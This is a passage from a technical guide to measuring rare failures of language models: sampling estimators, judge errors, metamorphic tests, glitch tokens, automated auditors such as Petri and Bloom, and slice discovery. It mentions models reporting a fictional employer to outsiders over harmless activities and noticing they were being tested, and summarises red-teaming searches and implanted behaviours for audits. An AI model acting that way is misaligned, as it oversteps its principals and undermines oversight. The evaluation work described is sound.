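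They trained the proposal instead of adjusting it by hand, raising the probability of the target token while penalising large departures from the original model. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation used for training. But with 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, a model of about 120 million parameters, 95% of estimates were on average only within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That could be enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to detect a doubling after an update. A target token is also much easier to define and steer towards than a failure such as an agent deleting the wrong database.

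### Weighted ensembles and splitting

Evaluators can avoid building a proposal by spending more of their effort on replies that start badly. *Weighted ensemble sampling*, which Liu and colleagues adapted from a method for physical simulations, uses only the original model:

1. Start a fixed number of replies, say 100, and give each a weight of 0.01.
2. Let the model extend each reply by a few tokens.
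3. Sort the partial replies into bins according to how likely they seem to end in failure. Perhaps 98 look harmless and two look risky.
4. Give each bin the same number of places, here 50. Fill them by drawing from the replies already in the bin, with chances proportional to weight, and divide the bin's total weight equally among them. Each harmless reply now weighs 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each risky one 0.02/50 = 0.0004.
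5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of those that fail.

If five of the 50 risky copies end in failure and nothing else does, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Without copying, the two risky replies would probably have produced no failures. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins because copying never changes a bin's total weight, though a poor choice increases the variance.

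A judge's score can define the bins, but the first few words of a reply often give a judge little evidence. Liu and colleagues got better results by first grouping replies by the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and switching to the judge's score later.

Their main test used TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and estimated how often one opening led to a toxic story. The reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000 came from 13 toxic stories in about a million direct samples, so its standard error is about 28%. That error is too large to rank methods whose average estimates differ from the reference by 1% and 35%. The spread between runs is more informative. The best weighted ensemble had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, compared with about 2.9 for direct sampling with the same 14,336 replies, so it needed about half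 as many samples for the same precision. When the bins used only the toxicity score, the method did worse than direct sampling. Their runs of Angell and colleagues' importance sampling also did worse, with a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, which implies about 1.6 times the variance of direct sampling. One prompt and 40 runs are too few to establish which method is better, but savings of 10 to 20 times evidently do not carry over to every task.

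On Llama-3.1-8B, the failures were not very rare. For disinformation, the reference rate was 2.6%. The weighted ensemble's estimates varied by 0.52 percentage points between runs, about as much as direct sampling would with the same number of replies (0.50 points with 1,024 replies).

Mixed-bin ensembles have a clearer advantage if the definition of failure changes later. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their existing replies. Estimates from the mixed-bin ensembles stayed within 3% of the reference, while those from the two proposal-based methods fell to about 60% below it at the lowest threshold. A proposal built to produce severe failures rarely produces the milder ones that the new definition adds.

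*Multilevel splitting* is a related method that expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. If a reply must pass six levels to become a failure, and one in ten of the replies that reach each level passes it, the overall probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The evaluator can estimate each one-in-ten step from a modest sample by discarding the replies that fall short, copying those that pass, and varying the copies. Errors in the steps multiply, so a 20% overestimate at each of the six levels would make the result about three times too high.

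In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use another technique from physics. They take a complete reply, cut it at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favours extreme replies. They repeat this with several strengths of bias and combine the samples. It can be hard to reach a failure that looks nothing like the current reply through small edits. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this approach found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

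### How to score an estimate of one in a million

Comparing these methods requires a measure of error, and the usual ones work badly for tiny probabilities. If the true rate is one in a million, estimates of zero and two in a million have the same squared error, although an estimate of zero implies that the failure can't happen. Averages of squared error are also dominated by the least rare events. On a logarithmic scale, being off by a factor of ten counts the same however rare the event is, but an estimate of zero, which sampling methods often return, has infinite error.

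Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that avoids both problems. For a true rate q and an estimate p̂, it is

B = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from q to p̂

multiplied by q^(α − 2), so that the same relative error counts about equally at any rarity. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The loss is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that nobody can expect a better score by reporting something other than their honest best estimate. The exponent α sets the price of guessing too low relative to guessing too high. At α = 1.5, being ten times too low costs the same as being ten times too high. At α = 2, and ignoring ε, the underestimate costs 6.7 and the overestimate 1.4.

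The choice of α changed which method did better. Parulekar and Liu estimated how often random inputs make a small model's most probable next token a particular rare one. This is the rare-input problem, since the model's output is not random here. They compared their own version of splitting, which works on the model's internal activations, with an older method that tends to overestimate. With α = 1.5, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. With α = 2, the older method did better because its errors were mostly overestimates, which the score penalizes less.

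Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate the failure probability, while a team that has to investigate every alarm might not. Either way, they should fix α before seeing the results, so that they can't choose a loss that favors a particular method. The reference values in these tests were themselves uncertain because they came from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. A rate of one in a billion was therefore based on about four hits and had a relative standard error of 48%. Splitting on activations may also find extreme activations that don't correspond to any text a user could type.

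### Small changes of wording

An accurate estimate for one request may not hold when the request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways, without trying to get around refusals. The rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

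The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but fresh samples confirmed that the effect was real. In a subset of 100 requests, 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewrites drew at least one harmful reply in 100 from Llama-3.1-8B. Some rewrites changed the meaning slightly. In one, a customer who wanted to dispute a card payment no longer admitted that he was trying to trick the shop, so a model could reasonably be more willing to help him.

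The worst wording of a request can account for most of the risk. If 24 wordings each fail once in a million times, a 25th fails once in 1,000, and users choose among them equally, the average failure rate is about 41 in a million. An evaluator who tested one wording at random would underestimate that average by a factor of 41 in 24 cases out of 25.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

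A provider would also like to know how bad the worst of its future requests will be. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewrites and report that it reliably predicted the worst case among the other 70%. This was an easy test because they split the rewrites at random. The chance that all 25 versions of a request landed in the 70% is about one in 7,500, so nearly every rewrite in that group was a new wording of a request they had already measured.

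Simple counting also fails beyond the range of the data. If no test request exceeds τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1, so the predicted risk is zero however large the deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) extrapolates using *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under broad conditions, the maximum of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions, so the highest results in a small test can indicate how the maximum will grow in a larger one.

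In a simple forecast of this kind, an evaluator estimates the failure probability of each of 1,000 test requests and looks at the highest estimates. Suppose 100 requests have failure probabilities above one in 100 million, ten are above one in a million, and one is above one in 10,000. Each time the threshold rises a hundredfold, the share of requests above it falls tenfold. If the pattern continues, one request in 10,000 will fail more than 1% of the time. A deployment with 10,000 requests would then have a 63% chance of receiving at least one such request, although the 1,000-request test had only about a 10% chance of including one.

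The forecast depends on very few data points. If the share falls by a factor of 20 at each step beyond one in a million, such requests are a quarter as common as predicted. The pattern also cannot continue indefinitely, because two more steps would imply a failure probability of 100.

Jones and colleagues applied their method to Claude 3 and 3.5, models from 2024, according to Dorman and colleagues. Estimating the probability of any harmful reply by repeated sampling took too much computation, so they used the probability of a specific reply written by hand. This can only underestimate the total probability, since a model can usually express the same harmful content in many ways. Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates instead. Better estimates would still assume that future requests resemble the test requests. That assumption can fail when inputs drift, and it will certainly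 fail when attackers learn from each attempt.

### Who can run these methods, and on what

Importance sampling requires the probability of every token under both models, and the best weighted ensembles also use internal representations. A provider has this information, but a customer of a hosted model usually doesn't and can only sample directly.

The published tests used small open-weight models, mostly with a single request and a short reply. Models that reason at length produce far more tokens, and agents act over many turns. The same formulas apply in principle, but the importance weights can become more uneven with each additional token. An evaluator also has to simulate the user's side of a long conversation.

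An estimate applies only to the sampling settings used to produce it. Many services use top-p sampling, which discards the least probable tokens, so some replies with a tiny probability at temperature 1 can never occur in deployment. Other failures come from outside the model. An estimate made on a correctly configured copy would not have included the effects of the routing fault that sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers.

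### False alarms from the judge

Every method described here needs a way to decide which replies are failures, usually a judge model when the failures are harmful or wrong answers. A judge that seems excellent on ordinary tests can be useless for measuring very low failure rates.

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 replies and the judge wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000. In a million replies, the system will fail about 100 times and the judge will wrongly flag about 1,000 good replies. If the judge also catches every failure, about ten flags in eleven are false, and the measured failure rate is about 11 times the true rate.

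In theory, the evaluator can correct for false flags, but this requires a very accurate estimate of the judge's false-positive rate. If f is that rate, s is the share of real failures the judge catches, and m is the measured failure rate, the true failure rate is (m − f)/(s − f). To estimate f with a standard error of one in 100,000, a tenth of the true failure rate in this example, the evaluator would need about 10 million replies that people had confirmed as good.

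False flags could also inflate the result for Llama-3.1-8B. With 10,000 replies per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one good reply in 7,400 would find at least one "harmful" reply to 74% of requests even if the model never produced one. False flags probably don't explain the whole figure, because the same judge found harmful replies to only 17.9% of requests with Olmo-3-7B. That would be impossible if it wrongly flagged more than about one in 50,000 good replies from that model. However, the judge's error rate could differ between models, for example if one tends to refuse and then add general information. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors can affect their estimates.

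Importance sampling can make false flags harder to notice. The good proposal in the earlier example produces harmless replies half as often as the target, so each harmless reply has a weight of about 2. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, about 95% of runs with 100 replies would include no false flag and look accurate. In the other 5%, each false flag would add about 0.02 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true rate.

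But the proposal also makes the flags easier to check by hand. In that example, people would read about 50 flagged replies per run instead of the 1,100 from a million direct samples, and more than 99% of those 50 would be real failures. They would also need to read some unflagged replies, because a failure the judge misses adds nothing to the estimate.

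## Writing and searching for rare and adversarial test inputs

When the logs contain too few rare inputs, evaluators write them by hand, generate them from templates or with another language model, or run a program that searches for inputs on which the system fails. Reweighting corrects for the share of rare requests in a test, and importance sampling can estimate how often a given request fails, but neither method produces new requests.

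### Turning incidents into tests

Past failures are a good first source of test inputs because these inputs have already occurred in real use. An engineer reduces the incident to the smallest input that still triggers the failure, removes personal data and writes down what an acceptable reply must contain. The test should fail on the faulty version of the system and pass on the repaired one. If nobody runs it on the faulty version, they may not notice that the test checks nothing, as happened with Wei Wu's assistant.

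A test that only replays the exact incident will catch little else. Claude Code's deletion bug affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a useful test would resume sessions after idle periods of different lengths and check over the next ten turns that the earlier reasoning is still there. The test would have to run on the whole product, because the bug was not in the model.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) lists an incident-based test set from Weval, which publishes evaluations. The set tests models with snippets of real conversations about delusions, conspiracy theories and self-harm, taken from lawsuits, news reports and research. Sets like this favour failures that somebody noticed, because they draw on published incidents.

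### Templates that vary one property

A template is a sentence with slots, such as "Will cancelling my [type of payment] today stop tomorrow's payment?" If only one slot changes, a change in accuracy suggests that the property in that slot is responsible.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made this systematic with CheckList, a method and tool for testing language software. The tester fills in a grid of linguistic capabilities, such as handling negation, against types of test. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the three types. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples of one behaviour. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, and a directional expectation test makes a change that should alter the answer in a known way.

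A team responsible for a commercial sentiment analysis model, which rates text as positive or negative, had already tested it extensively but found new bugs with CheckList. In a separate user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. Those counts don't measure how many users each bug affected. The models are long out of date, but invariance and directional tests remain useful because they don't need a reference answer.

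### A metamorphic test from property to pass rule

Both of those are *metamorphic tests*, a technique that software testers have used since 1998. A metamorphic test runs a system on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs stand in the relation they should. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ and a system f,

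Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If the inputs satisfy the input relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the output relation Rₒ. The bank assistant from earlier could have a test like this:

1. Choose a property of correct answers. Whether cancelling a standing order today stops tomorrow's payment does not depend on the language of the question.
2. Take an English question, x₁, from the logs. Nobody needs to know the right answer.
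3. Translate it into Welsh to get x₂, and leave the system prompt, account data and earlier conversation unchanged. A Welsh speaker confirms that the two questions mean the same, so Rᵢ holds.
4. Sort each reply by whether it tells the customer that the payment will stop. Rₒ requires the same verdict in both languages.
5. Ask each question five times and take the majority verdict. The pair passes if the two majorities agree.

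The evaluator repeats each question because replies vary by chance. Suppose the assistant gives one verdict 80% of the time and the opposite verdict 20% of the time, in both languages. With one reply per question, 32% of pairs would fail even though language made no difference. With five replies per question, 11% would fail. The evaluator can measure this background rate by pairing the English question with itself. Cho and colleagues' catalogue includes a relation of this kind, in which the input does not change.

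The test has an obvious gap. If the assistant gives the same wrong answer in both languages, the pair passes.

### How often metamorphic tests are right

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them, and ran 561,267 tests on three models from 2023 and 2024. On average 18% of the tests violated their relation, but the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. In one case GPT-4 correctly judged that a premise neither supported nor contradicted a statement, then changed its verdict when the wording changed.

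The original inputs had reference answers, so the researchers could check what the metamorphic tests missed. In about 27% of tests the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held, and in about 10% the answer was wrong and the relation failed. The tests therefore flagged only about a quarter of the wrong answers. They also flagged about 17% of the cases where the original answer was right. Such a flag can expose a fault on the altered input that the reference answer would not have revealed.

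The three researchers read 967 violations and judged 62% of them to be real faults. They had sampled about three from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that seldom failed counted as much as one that failed constantly, and the share of real faults among all violations could be quite different. Bad alterations were the most common cause of false alarms. One misspelling test turned "capital" into "apitpul", which arguably makes it a different question. Other false alarms came from the program that compared free-text replies, which did not always treat two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as equivalent.

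Rerunning a test does not show which violations are real faults and which are false alarms. In one study, researchers reran 99,099 violations nine times each. Among the violations they had read, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed in all ten runs, including the original. A false alarm caused by a badly altered input can recur because the input is the same in every run, so someone has to read it.

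*LLMORPH* (2026) describes the tool used for these tests. It accepts unlabelled inputs and lets users add their own tasks. Better models than those in the study may well violate fewer relations, but an evaluator still needs to check the alterations and the comparisons.

### Under-trained tokens

Knowing how a failure arises can greatly narrow the search for inputs that trigger it. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually gets its vocabulary from a different, smaller dataset than the one used to train the model, so some tokens may appear rarely or never in the model's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) calls these under-trained tokens and introduces automatic ways to find them in open-weight models. People also call them glitch tokens because text that contains one can make a model behave strangely. They may also make safeguards easier to bypass.

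In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li et al. (2024) analysed 7,895 glitch tokens from ten models, three of them commercial. Their detector looks for clusters of tokens with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.

An evaluator with access to the model can check every token in its vocabulary, because the vocabulary is finite, but cannot check every possible sentence. *GlitchPatch* (2026) describes a repair for glitch tokens that leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead changes how the affected text is split into tokens. It cites GlitchMiner, a 2026 method that uses the model's gradients to search for glitch tokens.

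### Tests written by language models

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one model wrote test questions, a second answered them, and a classifier flagged harmful replies. The method found tens of thousands of failing cases. Newer tools simulate whole conversations, including the results of an agent's tool calls.

In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a person describes a scenario in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user, invents tools and documents, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user, and people read the most interesting transcripts. The Rundown AI lists Meridian Labs as Petri's current steward.

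In a pilot on 14 models, Anthropic combined 111 scenarios with five auditors and five judges. That gave 2,775 scores per model, but these were far from independent because they all came from the same 111 scenarios. When a judge scored the same transcript twice, the two scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic calls the overall scores "rarely useful in absolute terms" because many scenarios do not try to elicit the behaviour being scored. It considers comparisons between models more informative.

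Measuring what automated auditors miss requires faults that are known in advance, so for *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers implanted unwanted behaviours in test models. One agent, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, found seven of ten behaviours, but people had to review many transcripts to get that result. With only ten behaviours, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. A second agent wrote evaluations for behaviours that a researcher had named, and in 88% of its runs the evaluations distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, which matter most when evaluating rare-input failures. Implanted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

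Bloom, a tool that Gupta and colleagues built, measures one named behaviour. It expands a researcher's description of the behaviour, generates scenarios, runs them with the target model and has a judge model score each transcript from 1 to 10. The researchers tested it on ten models with system prompts that made them behave oddly, and it distinguished nine of them from the unaltered versions. The tenth was prompted to promote itself, but the unaltered model did so about as much. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, although the researchers had refined the judging instructions partly by studying that judge's mistakes. They consider Bloom less suitable for checking objective correctness, such as whether code works.

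A failure rate from Bloom means little without the configuration that produced it. With Bloom's variety setting at 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten scenarios with five versions each. If results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the 50 tests would be about as informative as 17 independent ones. The choice of models also affects the results. On one implanted behaviour, the altered and unaltered models differed by about six points when Claude Opus 4.1 ran the conversations and by one point when GPT-5 did.

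### Searching for inputs that fail

A search program uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next ones. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) start from a description of the behaviour they want to find. They first train a model to work backwards from a behaviour to prompts that might have produced it. They then use reinforcement learning to reward that model for prompts that make the target model more likely to show the behaviour, and a further step makes the prompts more varied.

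A search that rewards only success often settles on one failure and repeats it with small changes. *DiveR-CT* (2024) addresses this by also rewarding prompts that differ in wording and meaning. An evaluator should group variants that share a cause and count the groups, so that 500 rewordings of one failure count once. *WeirdChat*, a catalogue from the non-profit research lab Transluce, counts behavioural patterns. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) elicited more than 1,300 of them automatically. They say that odd behaviour has become harder to find as models have improved and often appears only after widespread use.

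Another way to avoid bizarre inputs is to search for kinds of request that lead to bad replies. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, train one model on real queries to propose categories and another to write ordinary queries within each category. A scoring model rates how badly each reply breaks a stated principle, and a filter lowers the scores of queries that ask for bad behaviour. The search then favours categories with high average scores. Across seven models and 12 principles, two versions of the search beat random sampling of categories in every setting. In one finding, questions about the future of technology were much more likely to draw claims of AI supremacy if they both were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

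The researchers compared the methods by the score of the best category each one found. The scores came from the same kind of model that guided the search, so some of the gain could come from categories that this kind of model scores too highly. Humans should therefore grade fresh replies from any category before anyone acts on it.

One advantage of a category over a single prompt is that the evaluator can count how often it appears in the logs. If 0.05% of real requests fall into the category and 20% of a random sample of those requests fail, the category adds one failure per 10,000 requests. The sample has to come from the logs because generated queries may be easier or harder than real ones.

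### What a failure rate on searched-for inputs means

A search keeps only the inputs on which the system fails. A collection of 200 such inputs has a 100% failure rate whether the search tested 300 candidates or three million, so the rate doesn't show how often the system fails in real traffic. Anthropic explicitly limits its audits to finding the most concerning actions a model might attempt when it has the opportunity, and they don't measure how often that opportunity arises in real life.

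Transluce has tried to use its searches to get some information about how often behaviors occur. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, which features the lab, describes a "propensity bound", a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's replies fit a written description. Any such limit depends on an assumed mix of prompts, which may not match a particular service's traffic.

Inputs found by searching are still useful for proving that a failure is possible, finding its cause, and checking whether a repair worked. But comparing versions on them is easy to get wrong. In the reruns by Cho and colleagues, the violations recurred only about 61% of the time on average. A team that stored those cases and ran them again would see the failure rate drop from 100% to about 61% without having changed anything.

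Searching against only one version creates a larger bias. Suppose two versions each fail on 1% of a large pool of inputs, and their failures are independent. If an evaluator collects 200 inputs that defeat the old version, the new version will fail on about two of them and look almost perfect. A fair comparison searches against both versions with the same effort, combines the inputs found, and collects new replies to all of them from both versions.

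The evaluator should store each of these items with its origin, the date, the version that failed and the group of variants it belongs to. The evaluator should report their results on a separate line, for example "3 of 40 known failure groups still fail". Like other written prompts, these items have no traffic weight, so they should stay out of the overall rate. If an item suggests that a whole slice is weak, the evaluator should then draw random requests from that slice.

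### Unrealistic, mislabelled and ageing tests

Simulated users often don't write like people. Anthropic compared Petri's simulated messages with a large collection of human chats and found that the simulated messages had 5.8 times as many questions per message and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. Some scenarios contained signs that they were tests, such as dates from before the model's training data ended. Models can also react to the story more than to the facts. In one set of scenarios, models sometimes reported their fictional employer to outsiders over activities that the documents described as harmless. A failure in such a scenario is real behaviour, but it may never occur in deployment.

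Bloom's judge can also rate each transcript for realism, validity and signs that the model recognised it was being tested, so that researchers can discard the worst transcripts. In the example Gupta and colleagues give, discarding them slightly raised the measured rate of the behaviour. Evaluators should set the filter's threshold before seeing the results and report the rate with and without the filter.

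Wrong labels are a particular problem in test sets built by search. A search for replies that a judge marks as failures will also find replies that the judge marks as failures by mistake, and searching harder may find more of them. A person should confirm each item before it becomes a permanent test, preferably without knowing which method produced it.

Tests also become less useful over time. Anthropic attributes this to test items leaking into the training data of new models and to tasks becoming too easy as models improve. Tuning a system against a test also makes the test less useful, because a system tuned until it passes five known variants of a failure may still fail a sixth. An evaluator can guard against this by withholding half the variants in each group from the developers who make the repair. If the system passes every visible variant but only 60% of the hidden ones, the repair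 was too narrow. Once developers have seen the hidden variants, the evaluator has to write new ones.

Old test items are still useful for checking that a repaired failure has not returned, but a perfect score on them is no longer strong evidence that the system handles similar inputs well. Tools such as Bloom can generate a new set from the same description, but it may be harder or easier than the old one. Running one unchanged version of the system on both sets shows how much of a difference in scores comes from the tests.

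## Finding the input types on which a system fails

An evaluator with a set of graded replies can sort them by type of input and compare the failure rates, but first has to decide which types to compare. A list written in advance may leave out the type that matters. A program can try thousands of types instead, but some of them will show high failure rates by chance.

### Slices chosen in advance

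Evaluators commonly start by dividing requests into slices by language, length, kind of task, user group and tool use. Logs often record these properties, or a program can compute them. Tool use needs care because the system decides when to use a tool. If a slice consists of requests where the assistant looked up the customer's account, its contents will change when a new version looks up accounts less often. Defining the slice as requests that need an account lookup avoids this problem, because that depends only on the request.

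A failure may also depend on something nobody thought to record. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) describes a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, noticed while reviewing its mistakes that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. He then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether the image showed a drain.

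The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated, for whom a missed diagnosis is far less dangerous.

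Reading the mistakes worked here because the pattern was common. A rare type of input might contribute only one or two mistakes, too few for a reader to notice a pattern. Experts can also list important subtypes in advance and label the test data by subtype. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip fracture model, which detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. The test set had just 38 subtle fractures, so the model missed about four, and the 95% interval for its detection rate on them runs from roughly 76% to 96%.

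Experts cannot list a subtype that nobody knows about. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures do not always match the metadata developers have. Similarly, a bank's logs might record the language and length of a question but not whether it mentions two different dates.

### Searching combinations of recorded properties

If the logs record many properties, a program can search through combinations of them. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced Slice Finder, a tool that does this. It starts with single properties, such as "education = doctorate", and compares each slice (the examples with that property) with the rest of the data. A significance test checks whether the slice's higher average loss (a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions) could be due to chance, and an effect size measures the difference relative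 to the spread of individual losses. If a slice passes both checks, Slice Finder reports it. Otherwise it adds another property and tests again, so it reports large slices with short descriptions first. For a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, the average loss was 0.35 overall but 0.56 for about 400 people with doctorates.

Because Slice Finder does not look inside a slice it has already reported, it can miss a worse one within it. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, instead search for the highest-scoring slices among all combinations. Adding a condition can never increase a slice's size or its total error, so their program can skip many combinations that have no chance of a high score. If s is a slice's share of the items and r is its error rate divided by the overall error rate, its score is

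α(r − 1) − (1 − α)(1/s − 1)

The score rises with the error rate and falls as the slice gets smaller. The user chooses the weight α, which must be above 0.5 for any slice to score above zero.

The choice of α can determine whether SliceLine finds a rare-input failure. In the earlier example of an update that cuts accuracy to 50% on 1% of traffic, the damaged slice has 4.8 times the average error rate. With α at 0.95, the slice scores about −1.3, and SliceLine discards it because only slices with positive scores are returned. With α at 0.97, the slice scores about 0.7. By default, SliceLine also ignores any slice with fewer than 32 items or less than 1% of the data.

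### Clustering inputs and describing the clusters

Unlike a search of the logs, clustering can find a property that the logs don't record, because it works on the inputs themselves. A model converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. A program then groups inputs with similar embeddings and looks for groups with many errors.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on their X-rays. Among the X-rays of collapsed lungs, 17% of the high-error group showed drains, compared with 84% of the low-error group, so a person comparing the groups would probably have noticed the difference. The method was much less useful on bone X-rays. Metal hardware, which made abnormal cases easier to detect, appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

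*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added descriptions in words of the inputs on which a classifier fails. It uses a model that places images and text in the same space, groups images by their position, true label and predicted label, and then finds phrases close to each group. The researchers tested it on 1,235 cases, each with a known slice, or group of inputs, on which the classifier failed. The slice was rare in the training data, had many wrong labels, or broke a correlation that the classifier relied on. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%.

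Domino forms its groups using the model's predictions, so some groups will have high error rates in the same data even if their inputs aren't difficult. To check whether a group's inputs are difficult, an evaluator has to describe the group in terms of the input alone and measure the model's error rate on other examples that fit the description.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 slices (groups of photos) from Domino and a similar tool, and asked them to write down where they thought an object detection model failed. They then measured the model's accuracy on up to 40 photos that matched each description. People were right more often when they used the tools than when they saw a random sample of errors. But a description that fitted more of the slice's photos was no more likely to be right. For example, most of the photos in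 a slice can show snow even if the model does as well on other snowy photos as on photos without snow. People also often described the same slice differently.

The embeddings can also leave out the cause of a failure. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training makes networks insensitive to variations that should not matter, which could include small differences in how a hospital takes its images. If such a variation causes errors anyway, the network's embeddings may not separate the affected images from the rest.

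Descriptions from a language model can also be misleading. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that the language model has no connection to how the failing model reached its answers. A plausible description is better treated as a hypothesis to be tested. *GH-ESD* (2025) does this for vision systems: a language model proposes failure patterns, and another model checks them against regions of the images.

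### Discovery methods for language models

Most of this work is on classifiers, whose answers are easy to mark right or wrong. According to *CASPER* (2026), which uses slices to choose regression tests, EDisa, an earlier method for text, handles only classification tasks and models that read text without generating it.

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, compare how well two language models predict existing text, which removes the need for correct answers. For each word, they combine a 768-number embedding of the word in context with the probability that each model gave it. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each word's numbers with a few recurring features, learns 3,000 features from about 80 million words. The researchers keep a feature if the typical difference between the two models' probabilities is large enough for words with that feature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then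 labels each remaining feature from up to 50 examples and checks the label in a second round. The researchers correct or discard labels that are still wrong.

The features found are much more specific than slices such as "fiction" or "code". One was the word "were" in phrases like "if you were". Larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect. The method also found differences in formatting and sentence structure between models with nearly the same average score. However, predicting a word well is not the same as answering a question well. Tjuatja and Neubig also judge the results mainly by inspection and do not count how many features hold up on other text.

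An evaluator who has noticed a few related failures may want to find more like them. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to recognise a slice from the internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B, and a person labels the inputs whose classification is least certain. On several slices of a data set of online comments, this method reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the slice labels. For comments with a "disagree" reaction, the best setup was 85.8% accurate after 250 of 12,504 labels.

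The reduction in labels needed varied a lot between slices. With a simpler classifier, a few hundred labels were enough for comments about women or Christians, but results for the "disagree" and "sad" slices barely improved with fewer than 1,000. The 85.8% is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the slice, because a classifier that always answers "no" is 80% accurate if 80% of comments are outside the slice. The data set already defined the slices, so the experiment measured how many labels a classifier needs to learn a known slice and did not test whether it can discover an unknown one.

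### Why the worst of many slices looks worse than it is

Suppose an evaluator sorts 2,000 graded replies into 40 slices of 50, and the system's true failure rate is 10% in every slice. The slices will average about five failures each, but the worst will show about ten by chance, a 20% failure rate. The evaluator may spend a week looking for the cause, yet 50 new requests from that slice would produce five failures on average.

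When slices do differ, the one with the highest observed failure rate is likely to rank first partly because it is difficult and partly by chance, so its observed rate still tends to be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, found an example in LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents. They divided 115 questions into two halves and compared error rates for 34 properties. In one half, Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate was 36 percentage points lower on texts with a high density of entity phrases, such as names. In the other half, the difference was 5 points. The 36-point difference looked significant by itself (p = 0.008), but not after correction for the 34 comparisons (p = 0.28).

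If no slice differs from the rest, the chance that at least one of m independent tests is significant at the 0.05 level is

1 − 0.95ᵐ

If slices are tested independently at the 5% significance level and none truly differs, the chance of at least one false discovery is 34% for 8 tests, as Chung and colleagues note, 64% for 20 and 87% for 40. Sagadeeva and Boehm thought SliceLine was unlikely to produce false discoveries because it sets a minimum slice size and people inspect the results. But a minimum of 32 items does little to reduce chance differences, and people can easily think of a reason why a slice should be difficult.

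### Correcting for the number of slices

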